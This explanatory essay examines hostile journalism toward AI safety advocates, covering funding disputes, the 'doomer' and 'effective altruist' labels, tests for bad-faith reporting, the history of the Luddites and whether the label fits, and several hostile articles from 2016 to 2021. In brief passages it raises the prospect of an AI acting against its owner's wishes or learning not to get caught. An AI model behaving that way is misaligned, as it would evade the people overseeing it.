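# Hostile journalism, the "Luddite" label and AI safety advocacy

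## What is at issue when AI safety advocates meet a hostile press?

AI safety advocates, who range from researchers and lobbyists to street protesters, do public and political work to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Their opponents call them doomers, a front for billionaires, or Luddites, after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Some reporters regard them with similar distrust. In September 2026 the US government joined the criticism. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) described how the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and how President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. Advocates worry that such treatment damages their credibility and slows the laws they want. Their critics reply that people who predict catastrophe and have rich backers should expect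 hard questions, which can be true even if the advocates' worry is justified.

### What the advocates fear and what they ask for

AI safety advocates mainly fear AI that outsmarts people. Engineers train modern systems on data instead of writing their rules by hand. Kaste (2025), reporting for the American broadcaster NPR, described the worry that this has made it harder to "align" AI, meaning to keep it in line with human interests. A system much cleverer than its makers might then act quickly to wipe out humanity. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argues this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many other advocates think catastrophe is merely possible and want precautions. Some want binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. The protest group PauseAI wants a temporary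 halt to the training of such models, and some protesters ask only that the head of each company promise to pause if all the others do.

### Who the parties are

For years most advocates avoided the public. They took jobs in AI companies, government or think tanks and tried to persuade the few people who made decisions. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, calls this strategy an "inside game". Soares's institute belongs to this older group of advocates, though Soares himself spoke at a San Francisco street protest in March 2026. ControlAI, a policy group founded in 2023, lobbies legislators and buys advertising. It once hired a blimp to fly over an international AI summit, and it has persuaded British MPs and Lords to sign a statement on the risk of extinction.

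The protest groups are newer and smaller. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and Holly Elmore runs a separate American organisation under the same name. Both organisations reject lawbreaking. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI, which does not reject it, in 2024. Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that she had earlier expelled them from PauseAI for wanting to break the law. Stop AI's protesters have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. Its present leaders say the group removed both founders in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence. Outsiders can easily confuse the two names, which matters a good deal when one group is in the news for something the other forbids.

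Much larger organisations from other causes have recently joined AI safety advocacy. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did PauseAI and ControlAI. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, which calls for a walkout on 20 October 2026, lists a nurses' union and the climate group Sunrise Movement among its partners.

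Critics press AI safety advocates hardest about their funding. Fortune (2025) reported an estimate by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, that a handful of donors had put more than $1 billion into work on "existential risk" from AI. She named the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted fraudster who founded the failed crypto exchange FTX. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, was by far the largest giver in her account. It has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and it rejects the charge that it spreads science-fiction gloom. A story about billionaires' money fits some advocates much better than others. PauseAI, for example, reports resources of $600,000 since 2023, and its largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, an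 older advocacy group.

Money from the AI industry funds both sides of the argument over safety rules. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to who funds whom in AI politics, Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit that campaigns for such rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes most of them. A super PAC is a US committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Brockman then withheld a planned second $25 million, partly because OpenAI staff revolted, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). These ties give outsiders reasonable grounds for suspicion. Daniel Filan, himself a safety researcher, remarked that if people deeply worried about the climate had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might think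 something had gone wrong.

Leading the Future's other big donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who are accelerationists, people who want AI developed fast with few legal limits. Accelerationists argue, in Gage's summary, that AI will bring abundance, while regulation protects incumbents and helps China. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the committee started with more than $100 million. According to Gage, super PACs on this side had spent $27.9 million on the midterm elections by 6 November 2026, while committees that favour safety rules or campaign against AI-industry money had spent $44.4 million. So the safety advocates are no longer obviously the poorer side.

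Not every critic of AI safety advocacy wants less regulation, however. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously but argue that talk of superintelligence makes AI governance less effective. Gage counts six factions in American AI politics, and McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, also warns against picturing two opposing sides. An unfriendly article may come from any of these factions.

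### "Effective altruist" and "doomer"

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. It began in 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started a pledge to give at least a tenth of one's income to the most effective charities. Malaria and farm animals were early causes. AI later became a major one, particularly among "longtermists", who give great weight to future generations. Bankman-Fried was the movement's best-known donor, and his fraud conviction damaged its reputation.

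AI safety and effective altruism are different, but Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* concedes that outsiders can hardly tell them apart, since they share donors, conferences and many people. The movement is also easy to caricature. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey in which about 70% of members leaned left, 69% were men and the average age was 32. Yet some groups that critics associate with effective altruism strongly oppose it. ControlAI has published a long criticism of Open Philanthropy, and a Stop AI protester stormed the stage at an effective altruism conference to abuse the speaker. A careful reporter specifies whether "linked to effective altruism" means a grant, a past job or a guess about someone's beliefs.

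"Doomer" is a mostly mocking name for someone who thinks AI may cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Kaste used it in quotation marks for people like Soares, who want to stop AI development. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, reported an effort to make Dario Amodei the face of the idea, although he runs a company that builds some of the most powerful AI. Because the label is applied to both Soares and Amodei, readers can learn very little from it about what either man wants.

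### Hostile, adversarial and bad-faith coverage

Hostile coverage is any coverage that is unfavourable to its subject in tone or choice of material, whether or not it is fair. Adversarial reporting is meant to test or expose its subject, and it can be entirely accurate and fair. Bad-faith journalism is presented as journalism, but the person producing it knowingly misleads people about the facts, its purpose or who is behind it.

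"Knowingly" is the awkward word, because nobody can observe a reporter's intentions. Four things that an outsider can check serve as evidence of them:

- A false identity. The reporter gives an invented name, employer or purpose. Serious newsrooms occasionally allow undercover work where the public interest is strong and no open method would do, so the follow-up question is whether the reporter disclosed the deception on publication and could justify it.
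- Concealed funding. Someone with a stake in the story pays for it and the audience is not told. Disclosed funding is a different matter: Transformer tells readers that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, and they can discount its work as they see fit.
- Refusal to correct a proven error. The subject sends documents that settle a point of fact, and the outlet leaves the mistake standing.
- Quotation against its meaning. The full recording or text reverses the sense of the words in print.

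Each of these needs more than a suspicion. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, wrote of tabloid pieces that "look as if they may have been planted", but showing that they were would take a contract, a payment or an admission. Johnston also grants that well-funded safety groups deserve scepticism. Corrections likewise require distinguishing errors from labels. When Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* appeared in November 2025, PauseAI supporters objected to the description "anti-AI", since many of them like technology and oppose only the race to build machines of general human-level ability. The editors updated the piece to clarify this. Five months later, the headline of Goldman's article in *Fortune* again used "anti-AI groups". That wording is disputable, but it is hardly a proven error that someone refused to fix.

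The hardest cases involve quotation. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, hired the podcast host John Sherman to lead its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman regretted the words and said he had meant that the public would reasonably want AI shut down once it understood the danger. The clips were misleading if the rest of the recording supports that explanation, but they quoted him correctly if he offered it only afterwards.

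A story can be unwelcome without being dishonest. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) is hostile from the headline on, but it openly argues that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that leave AI less transparent and in fewer hands, so readers can weigh the argument and disagree. Goldman's article is a more painful example. In April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and it emerged that he had posted on PauseAI's public chat server. Elmore told Goldman that she felt "really smeared" by the connection. Goldman printed that, along with both groups' condemnation of the attack, PauseAI's statement that none of the man's 34 messages explicitly called for violence, and a scholar's warning against lumping peaceful campaigners with extremists. She also printed Weiss-Blatt's charge that apocalyptic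 talk radicalises anxious young people. None of this is dishonest by any of the four tests. The article may still have hurt PauseAI, because an article's fairness doesn't determine how much damage it does.

### How a story gets its angle

A frame is the angle that a news story gives its subject by what it selects, stresses and names. Usually a reporter decides what kind of event has happened, and that decision determines whom to interview. Coverage of the firebombing shows how differently reporters can frame the same event. Goldman treated it as a story about two organisations under scrutiny, and so interviewed their leaders and a critic. That framing leads readers to ask whether PauseAI is dangerous. Transformer treated the attack as a story about a movement too insular to give angry people anything useful to do, and interviewed organisers who want a broader one, which leads readers to ask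 whether PauseAI is too small.

The sources reporters use matter as much as the angles they take. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen reviewed research on AI news and found that industry led most of the coverage. In a 2018 study of British media, nearly 60% of articles were tied to a company's product, initiative or announcement, and industry supplied 33% of the distinct sources, almost twice the share from universities. Most of these studies predate the chatbot boom, so the proportions may well have shifted, but the findings suggest that reporters covering AI have long had readier access to companies than to campaigners.

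Campaigners often get into the paper through conflict, oddity or money. Conflict gives editors a reason to run the story today. Oddity makes the story easy to picture, as when the San Francisco public defender's office made national headlines by having someone serve Altman with a subpoena on a theatre stage, in front of a basketball coach. Money leaves filings that a reporter can check by the deadline, unlike a forecast about superintelligence. Advocates know this and some make use of it, although the act that wins coverage can also set its tone. Michael Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices after finding a brief PauseAI protest too easy to ignore, told Transformer that pressure comes from "actually being annoying".

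### Four things that "harm" could mean

People who say that bad press hurts AI safety may mean any of four kinds of harm, and evidence for one kind often isn't evidence for another.

Lower public trust means that people believe the advocates less than they did. Researchers could measure this with an experiment that shows an attack to a randomly chosen group and not to others, or with repeated surveys about a named group before and after a burst of coverage. Surveys about AI itself would not measure it, because someone can worry about AI and still think the people who warn about it are cranks. Trust in the advocates could therefore have fallen even though Forlini reports that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and that anti-AI feeling seems to have grown since the administration began its attacks.

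AI safety advocates' policy defeats are hard to attribute to hostile coverage. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order on AI safety, and the European Union moved to weaken and delay its AI Act, but lobbying or fear of falling behind China could explain either. Evidence of the coverage's influence would include legislators or their staff citing it, amendments that borrow its wording, or similar bills that fared differently where the attacks did and did not run. A lack of voter support could also explain such defeats. PauseAI recounts that a member of the European Parliament agreed with its case but said she could not act without public support.

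The harm to organisations is more concrete. Donors may withdraw, recruits may go elsewhere and staff may spend the week on rebuttals, all of which would show up in accounts, application numbers and timesheets. Some fragmentary evidence already exists. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the questions about the firebombing began, and one of Stop AI's leaders told Goldman that some members now feared being too closely associated with the attack. However, the effects of the coverage are hard to separate from those of the crime it reported.

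Silence is the hardest of the four to detect, since an interview that a researcher declines or a speech that a candidate drops leaves no trace. Researchers could survey people anonymously about what they have held back and why, and compare what the targets of an attack published before and after it. Threats can also have the opposite effect. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that the prospect of a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" frightening politicians into silence moved him to start donating to candidates who take AI risk seriously.

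## Who were the Luddites, and does their name fit AI safety advocates?

Calling an opponent a "doomer" mocks their gloom, while calling them a "Luddite" compares them with a particular group of English workers who, according to the popular story, were afraid of machines and turned out to be wrong. Readers can check that comparison against the history. Much of the popular story is false, although the usual defence of the Luddites is also a little oversimplified.

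### The machine-breakers of 1811 to 1817

The Luddites were skilled textile workers, mostly in the Midlands and the north of England. In *Luddites and Luddism* (2004), Binfield dates their movement from March 1811 to April 1817. Britain was at war with Napoleon, the government's trade restrictions had shut textile makers out of foreign markets, and food was scarce and expensive. Parliament was also dismantling the old laws that protected their trades. According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, it repealed a ban on hiring untrained woollen workers in 1809, and weavers' petitions failed, including one that supposedly had more than 130,000 signatures. Trade unions had been illegal since 1799, according to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*.

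The trouble began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on hand-worked frames that they mostly rented from merchants called hosiers. The knitters accepted these frames, which the trade had used for about two hundred years, but objected to new wide frames that made large pieces of fabric to be cut up and sewn into cheap stockings. They thought these stockings were shoddy and damaged the trade's reputation. Some hosiers also cut the rates they paid and employed "colts", workers who had not finished the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required.

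The knitters escalated slowly. In February 1811 some of them broke into workshops in the village of Arnold and took the jack-wires, without which a frame is useless. Griffin writes that they left the wires in local churches as "hostages" for the hosiers' good behaviour. On 11 March magistrates dispersed a crowd that had gathered in Nottingham to complain, and that night some of the protesters went to Arnold and smashed about 60 frames. By November the attacks were bolder. One man died of a gunshot during a raid on a hosier's house at Bulwell, but the others forced their way in and destroyed the furniture and all the wide frames, leaving the standard frames alone. Later the Luddites broke some standard frames too, where the owner paid reduced rates or had women working them. They were defending a men's trade against, among other things, cheap female labour.

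Employers received threatening letters signed by Ned Ludd, sometimes as General Ludd or King Ludd. Griffin traces the name to a man who had destroyed frames in Leicester in 1779. But Binfield, interviewed for NPR's *Get with the times* (2026), said there is no evidence that Ludd existed or that the movement had a single leader, and that a mysterious leader was more threatening. The Nottinghamshire writings are surprisingly legalistic. The Luddites there appealed to a charter that Charles II had granted to the Company of Framework Knitters in 1663, and Binfield reads one declaration as treating the charter as strong enough to override an Act of Parliament. They saw themselves as enforcing the rules of the trade against people who broke them.

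Further north, in Yorkshire, the leading Luddites were croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds. A shearing frame could do the job with much less skill, and the croppers wanted the frames gone. About 300 Luddites wrecked a mill at Horbury in April 1812. A few days later, soldiers helped repel an attack on Rawfolds Mill, in which two Luddites died. Luddites then murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall, and raided houses for weapons. One Yorkshire leaflet called on people to take up arms and bring down "all Nobles and Tyrants". In Lancashire and Cheshire, crowds attacked steam-powered looms, often during food riots. NPR describes the original Luddites as smashing automated power looms, which is right for Lancashire but wrong for Nottinghamshire, where the movement began.

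Hobsbawm (1952) pointed out in *The machine breakers* that the government eventually deployed 12,000 troops, far more than Wellington took to the Peninsular War in 1808. It also used spies. In March 1812 Parliament raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from fourteen years' transportation to death. Lord Byron had opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged George Mellor, one of Horsfall's killers, and other Luddites. Perhaps 60 or 70 Luddites were hanged while the new law was in force, though judges seem to have sentenced them under older laws. Parliament later dropped the death penalty for frame-breaking, then restored it in 1817, when the movement was nearly over.

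Binfield argues that machinery was not the main cause of Luddism, because the movement faded once the government had lifted its trade restrictions, food had become somewhat cheaper and some employers had made concessions, even though the machines stayed. This is plausible for the Midlands but harder to accept for Yorkshire, where the soldiers and the hangings would have been enough to stop the croppers whatever they were angry about.

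### How historians read them

Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". He was writing against scholars who saw only blind rage in it. As late as 1950, a respectable book had called Luddism a "pointless, frenzied, industrial Jacquerie", meaning a peasant revolt. The knitters worked in small groups scattered over many villages and had no strike fund, so if some of them stopped work to protest against a pay cut, hungry neighbours might carry on at the lower rate. Breaking the frames made the stoppage effective because nobody could work a smashed frame, and the threat of more breakages gave the employer a reason to settle. English workers had used the method for more than a century, against raw materials, haystacks and employers' houses as well as machines.

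Hobsbawm acknowledged that some workers hated labour-saving machinery, but argued that even they were selective. Rioters in Lancashire in 1778–80 spared spinning machines with up to 24 spindles and destroyed the larger ones, suitable only for factories. Notoriously riotous coal miners accepted new techniques that did not affect their position. Machine-breaking also sometimes worked. Attacks by Wiltshire cloth workers in 1802 delayed mechanisation there, and after farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in 1830, the machines did not return on anything like the old scale.

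Thompson (1963), in *The Making of the English Working Class*, wanted to rescue the Luddites and other losers of the period from "the enormous condescension of posterity". He granted that their hostility to industry may have been backward-looking and their conspiracies foolhardy, but he objected to judging people only by whether later events went their way. Griffin explains that Thompson saw Luddism as coming when the state was abandoning laws that protected workers and imposing free-market economics on them against their will.

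The journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote *Blood in the Machine* and calls himself a Luddite, has given this tradition a new audience. He told NPR that the real Luddites opposed "technology being used to exploit people". That is a fair description of the Nottinghamshire knitters, but it also suits a present-day campaign against technology companies, and Thompson had complained about historians who read the past in the light of later preoccupations. Binfield thinks any use of the word outside its historical setting is a mistake, whether as a compliment or an insult.

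In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, the economic historians Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) are less admiring, comparing the Luddites to Occupy Wall Street, a protest with many causes and rather unclear goals. They agree that the Nottingham knitters cared more about wages and working practices than about mechanisation, and that machines in Lancashire were largely a convenient target. But they conclude that the Yorkshire croppers were well organised and clearly determined to slow mechanisation down. So the common defence that the Luddites were never against machines is true of only some Luddites.

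### Did later prosperity prove them wrong?

The economic case against the Luddites dates from their own time. In 1816 the radical journalist William Cobbett wrote them an open letter arguing that employers who saved on wages in one trade would spend the money on wages in another. By 1831 he had changed his mind, at least about threshing machines. Mokyr and colleagues give the modern version of the case, writing that the Luddites' fears of impoverishment "were not realized" because the machines of the time could replace only a limited number of human activities and created demand for others. Factories needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants. New industries followed, and a displaced weaver's child could become an engineer or a telegraph operator.

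All this took a long time, though. Mokyr and colleagues cite the economic historian Charles Feinstein, who estimated that British wages were less than 30% higher in the mid-1850s than in the 1780s. But Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that the real wages of handloom weavers more than halved between 1806 and 1820. In their account, prosperity spread widely only after about 1850, when a man who was 30 at the start of the frame-breaking would have been 69.

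The two pairs of claims are compatible, and the writers disagree mainly about what to stress. Mokyr and colleagues think the painful transition was largely confined to one generation. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on politics. They do not think rising productivity automatically raises wages, and they argue that employers could keep most of the gains because fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832 and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. The Luddites' declarations were largely right about their own wages and trades, which were their subject, though they would have been badly wrong as forecasts of their great-grandchildren's living standards.

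### From machine-breaker to insult

The Luddites were not especially unpopular locally at the time. Hobsbawm notes that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite, although plenty of small employers must have known who was breaking the frames. But Merchant told NPR that prosecutors presented them as misguided vandals, and that business interests soon found the word "Luddite" useful because nobody wants to be associated with a loser. Hobsbawm adds that Manchester's manufacturers liked to think of themselves as heroes and so exaggerated the riots they had faced. The labour movement eventually disowned the Luddites too. In 1956 a Labour spokesman assured the House of Commons that organised workers were not wedded to a "Luddite Philosophy".

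Griffin describes "Luddite" as "steeped in scorn", a shorthand for someone who refuses new technology without thinking. People also use it affectionately about themselves when they can't work a phone. According to an essay in The Conversation, entrepreneurs and experts who ask for a more measured approach to innovation are often called "neo-Luddites", even if they build technology for a living.

In 2015 a think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), nominated "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse for its annual Luddite Award, given for the year's worst anti-technology ideas. ITIF (2015) described neo-Luddites as people who have swapped sledgehammers for "bad ideas" and want a world largely free of risk and uncontrolled change. It credited the original movement to Ned Ludd, an Englishman who had supposedly led the destruction of mechanised looms. The other nine nominees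 included campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, states that limited the use of number-plate readers, and a paper industry that was resisting electronic labels. The AI "alarmists" won with 27% of a public vote. In the announcement, ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were not personally Luddites but said they had given "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse (ITIF, 2016). According to ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, the previous year's award had gone to state governments that stopped Musk's company Tesla from selling its cars directly to customers.

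The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark replied for the Future of Life Institute before the vote was over, in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015). They pointed out that thousands of AI researchers had signed open letters backing work on beneficial AI. By ITIF's standard, they argued, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener would be Luddites too, since both had warned that superhuman machines could be a problem. This is a good answer to the charge of hating technology, but it does little to show that the worry is justified, because brilliant inventors can be wrong about the future.

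Atkinson's more serious claim was that frightening talk would discourage funding. Russell and Tegmark answered that money was pouring into AI, including a billion dollars for the newly founded OpenAI, and later events have supported them. They also wrote that the beneficial-AI movement did not aim to slow AI research, but in March 2023 Tegmark's institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months.

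Technology investors have since taken up the theme. Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 listed "existential risk" among the slogans of a long campaign against technology and argued that slowing AI would cause deaths. In 2025, he called the idea that AI will destroy all the jobs an economic fallacy (Fortune, 2025). David George, a partner at Andreessen's firm, dismissed the "AI job apocalypse" in a May 2026 essay as a fantasy built on "bad economics and worse history" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The investor Chamath Palihapitiya told Axios (2026) that such talk ignores history. David Friedberg, an investor who advises the White House, used the word itself on the *All-In* podcast. NPR quoted him as saying that AI destroying jobs is "a Luddite idea that is being disproven every single day".

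Apart from the manifesto, all these remarks are about employment. None of them answers the fear of losing control of AI, although a listener could easily think they do.

### The argument inside the label

People who use the label rarely spell out the argument behind it. Written out, it would look something like this:

1. People in the past feared that new machines would do terrible harm, and they were wrong.
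2. The fear of AI is another fear of the same kind.
3. Therefore the fear of AI is wrong.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because a real alarm can come after any number of false ones. A fairer version of the argument would conclude only that the fear is probably wrong. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of how probably, based on the length of the record. If something hasn't happened in n trials, and nothing else is known about it, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next trial at 1/(n + 2). After twenty harmless technologies, the chance that the next one is catastrophic would be 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. After a hundred, it would be about 1%.

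The arithmetic shows how little a clean record can prove when the possible harm is human extinction. It does not estimate the risk from AI, because people have other evidence that could push the figure either way. Most people would not board an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing. Accelerationists reasonably reply that delay has downsides too. If AI would cure diseases and raise incomes, a policy of stopping everything with a small chance of disaster could do a great deal of harm.

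The claim that past fears proved wrong is weaker than it sounds, even for jobs. Acemoglu and Johnson give the example of Lancashire, where workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779. The machines then made yarn so cheap that demand for weavers soared, and weaving absorbed the displaced spinners. Many economists wrongly concluded that new machinery would always be as painless. David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. By then the power loom was already ruining the handloom weavers, who had no comparable trade to move into. In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter to his main work saying he had changed his mind.

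Past technologies may not be a fair sample either. Anyone who lists old scares to mock them will naturally choose those that came to nothing. These lists usually leave out correct warnings, such as those from factory inspectors about asbestos in the 1890s and from doctors about leaded petrol in the 1920s. People may have prevented other disasters by taking warnings seriously. Russell and Tegmark cite the biologists and chemists who supported bans on biological and chemical weapons, and nobody calls those scientists Luddites. No one would be alive to look back on a technology that had killed everybody, so the absence of such a case from history is weaker evidence than it seems. Smaller catastrophes and near misses are better evidence of how well people handle dangerous inventions, because people survive to study them.

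In an April 2026 interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, Friedberg said that humans are built to worry and have always seen some existential threat coming, such as a great flood, the plague or starvation. None of these is a technology, and people had good reason to fear the plague. It did not wipe out humanity, but it killed a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century.

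It is at least arguable that the fear of AI taking jobs is the same kind of fear the Luddites had. In a summary of their work for LSE, Mokyr and his co-authors were sceptical of forecasts of permanent mass unemployment, because these overlook new products and jobs that nobody has imagined yet. Their reasoning has held for two centuries, but it depends on their own explanation of why the Luddites' fears did not come true, which is that the machines could do only some of the things people do. Ricardo wrote in a private letter in 1821 that if machines could do all the work that labour does, nobody would want labour. The disagreement about AI and jobs is therefore about whether people will keep enough work that AI cannot do as well and as cheaply, and the history of the stocking frame cannot settle that.

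The Luddites feared what hosiers and mill owners would do with machines. A stocking frame did nothing until a knitter sat down at it. Many AI safety advocates, by contrast, fear losing control of an AI system, which might act by itself against the wishes of the company that owns it. Data about wages in the 1810s have no bearing on that fear. Critics can find older precedents for it, since, as Mokyr and colleagues point out, generations of literature have portrayed technology as possibly uncontrollable. But the myth of Prometheus was not a prediction about a particular machine that engineers then built and found to be harmless.

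Critics can fairly answer that every generation considers its own machine the exception, so advocates need to give specific reasons why AI differs. Whether those reasons are good is a technical question. Ben Landau-Taylor, a severe critic of the advocates, compares them in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) with the early Christians, with Marxists and with environmentalists who predicted imminent collapse, but he grants that such patterns do not directly bear on whether a given prediction is true. The history of false alarms is a decent reason to doubt confident forecasts of permanent mass unemployment, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the fear of losing control of AI.

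### Where the name fits and where it doesn't

"Luddite" usually means someone who rejects new technology without thinking, which is a poor description of most AI safety advocates. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. PauseAI's supporters objected even to the label "anti-AI", as the previous section described. Landau-Taylor's main complaint is that the advocates have sped AI up. In his account, they persuaded clever and ambitious people that superintelligence was possible and would be enormously powerful. The first investor in DeepMind met its founder at an event held by the organisation that is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and OpenAI's founders drew on the same ideas. Because Landau-Taylor is criticising the advocates, his evidence against the label is harder to dismiss.

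The name fits better when advocates want to stop something, as PauseAI and Nate Soares do. They can't use Russell and Tegmark's defence that nobody wants to slow research down. But they resemble the real Luddites more than the caricature. A halt on only the most powerful models resembles the Nottinghamshire knitters' attacks on wide frames, which spared the ordinary ones. A permanent ban would be closer to the croppers' campaign against the shearing frame.

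Moratoria on data centres are less selective. NPR reported in June 2026 that New York had moved closer to a legal pause on building new ones. Such a law would stop construction whatever the computers were for, including medical software or ordinary websites, which makes it easier to compare to indiscriminate machine-breaking. But people can oppose a data centre because of its noise or its use of electricity and water without having any view on AI catastrophe. It would be unfair to count these campaigns against AI safety advocates who have not joined them.

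The two movements also differ, not always in the modern one's favour. The Luddites were defending their own livelihoods, while most AI safety advocates say they are trying to protect everyone. The Luddites also had few lawful means of getting what they wanted, which sympathetic historians offer as an excuse for their frame-breaking. Today's advocates could not use that excuse for breaking the law, because they can vote, lobby and fund super PACs. Most of their organisations reject lawbreaking anyway.

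A pause may still be a bad idea, and Landau-Taylor argues against one without relying on the "Luddite" label. He sees no reason to think governments will handle AI more wisely in ten years than now, since he believes American institutions are getting worse. He also expects that a US government convinced of AI's importance would develop it for the military rather than shut it down. Advocates have to answer these arguments on their merits. They might reply that a pause could help even if governments grew no wiser, provided that safety research caught up in the meantime. Whether it would catch up depends on how much researchers could learn without newer models to study.

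Some AI safety advocates use the insult themselves. Landau-Taylor says that some doomers denounce other opponents of AI as Luddites, while others favour alliances with them. These opponents include Hollywood unions, people worried about misinformation and moralists who dislike machine-made "slop". He gives no example, so the remark is weak evidence of how common the habit is, but the temptation is easy to understand. Russell and Tegmark ended their reply to ITIF by calling their concerns "not Luddism, but common sense", which defends AI researchers against the label without disputing its use against anyone else. Historically, the name fits an actors' union that tries to stop studios from using machines to undercut its members' pay much better than it fits a computer scientist who worries about extinction. Such a union can also be a useful ally, as SAG-AFTRA already is.

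## What has hostile reporting on AI safety said, and how much of it was unfair?

Five cases from 2016 to 2025 cover most of what AI safety advocates complain about in hostile reporting, apart from the "Luddite" label. The basic facts reported were largely right. The unfair parts were mostly inferences, as when a writer took a remark out of context or treated loosely connected people as allies. None of the writers hid who they were, and no evidence has emerged that an interested party secretly paid for any of the articles.

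### Remarks out of context

In April 2016 the online magazine Slate ran two sceptical essays about AI safety. In one, Michael Chorost argued that an AI could not threaten humanity until it had feelings, because without feelings it could not want anything. Conn (2016), in *When AI Journalism Goes Bad*, replied for the Future of Life Institute that a machine needs only an objective. The program AlphaGo did not want to beat the world's best Go players, but its programmers had built it to win. Chorost also expected machines that evolved feelings to develop morals, since they would have to live among people who punished bad behaviour, but Conn answered that they might learn not to get caught instead.

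These are reasonable objections, but Conn described the essays as "full of inaccuracies" when the disagreement was philosophical. A blogger's response, *Let artificial intelligence evolve?* (2016), agreed completely with Chorost about wanting but called the idea that evolved machines would inevitably be moral "dangerously naive".

The complaint about the other essay, Elkus's *How to Be Good* (2016), was stronger. Elkus criticised Stuart Russell and others who want AI that is "provably aligned with human values". He thought the real question was which humans should decide those values, and accused Russell of ignoring it. But Russell had told an audience at CERN three months earlier that values differ between individuals and cultures, and had counted this among the obvious difficulties. Elkus relied on fragments of a single interview. He also told Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard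 textbook, to brush up on his AI history.

In *Too smart for our own good?*, which the Future of Life Institute reposted, the law and AI blogger Matt Scherer also accused Elkus of building straw men. But he agreed with Elkus that few values are universal, that engineers who assume a machine should maximise total benefit have already taken a side in ethics, and that the people at AI safety conferences were a poor cross-section of humanity. Conn took Elkus's line about "Western, well-off, white male cisgender" scientists to mean that Russell had no right to work on the problem, whereas Scherer thought Elkus was asking whether such a privileged group should decide for everyone.

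Elkus nearly fails the test of not using a quotation against its meaning. He quoted Russell accurately but used the words to attribute to him a view that Russell's other talks contradict. Nothing suggests that Elkus knew of those talks, so he was more likely careless than dishonest. Two days later, Slate also published an interview with Russell, Brogan's *Digital Genies* (2016), which even Conn thought explained Russell's work reasonably well.

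Five years later, a much bigger outlet, the New York Times, criticized the rationalists, a community devoted to clearer thinking in which many early ideas about AI risk took shape. Cade Metz's *Silicon Valley's Safe Space* (2021) was about the blog Slate Star Codex and its author, a psychiatrist who wrote as Scott Alexander. In *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson (2021) took the article's thesis to be that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He partly agreed, since some people who learn to think for themselves will think bad things, but he considered the risk worth taking.

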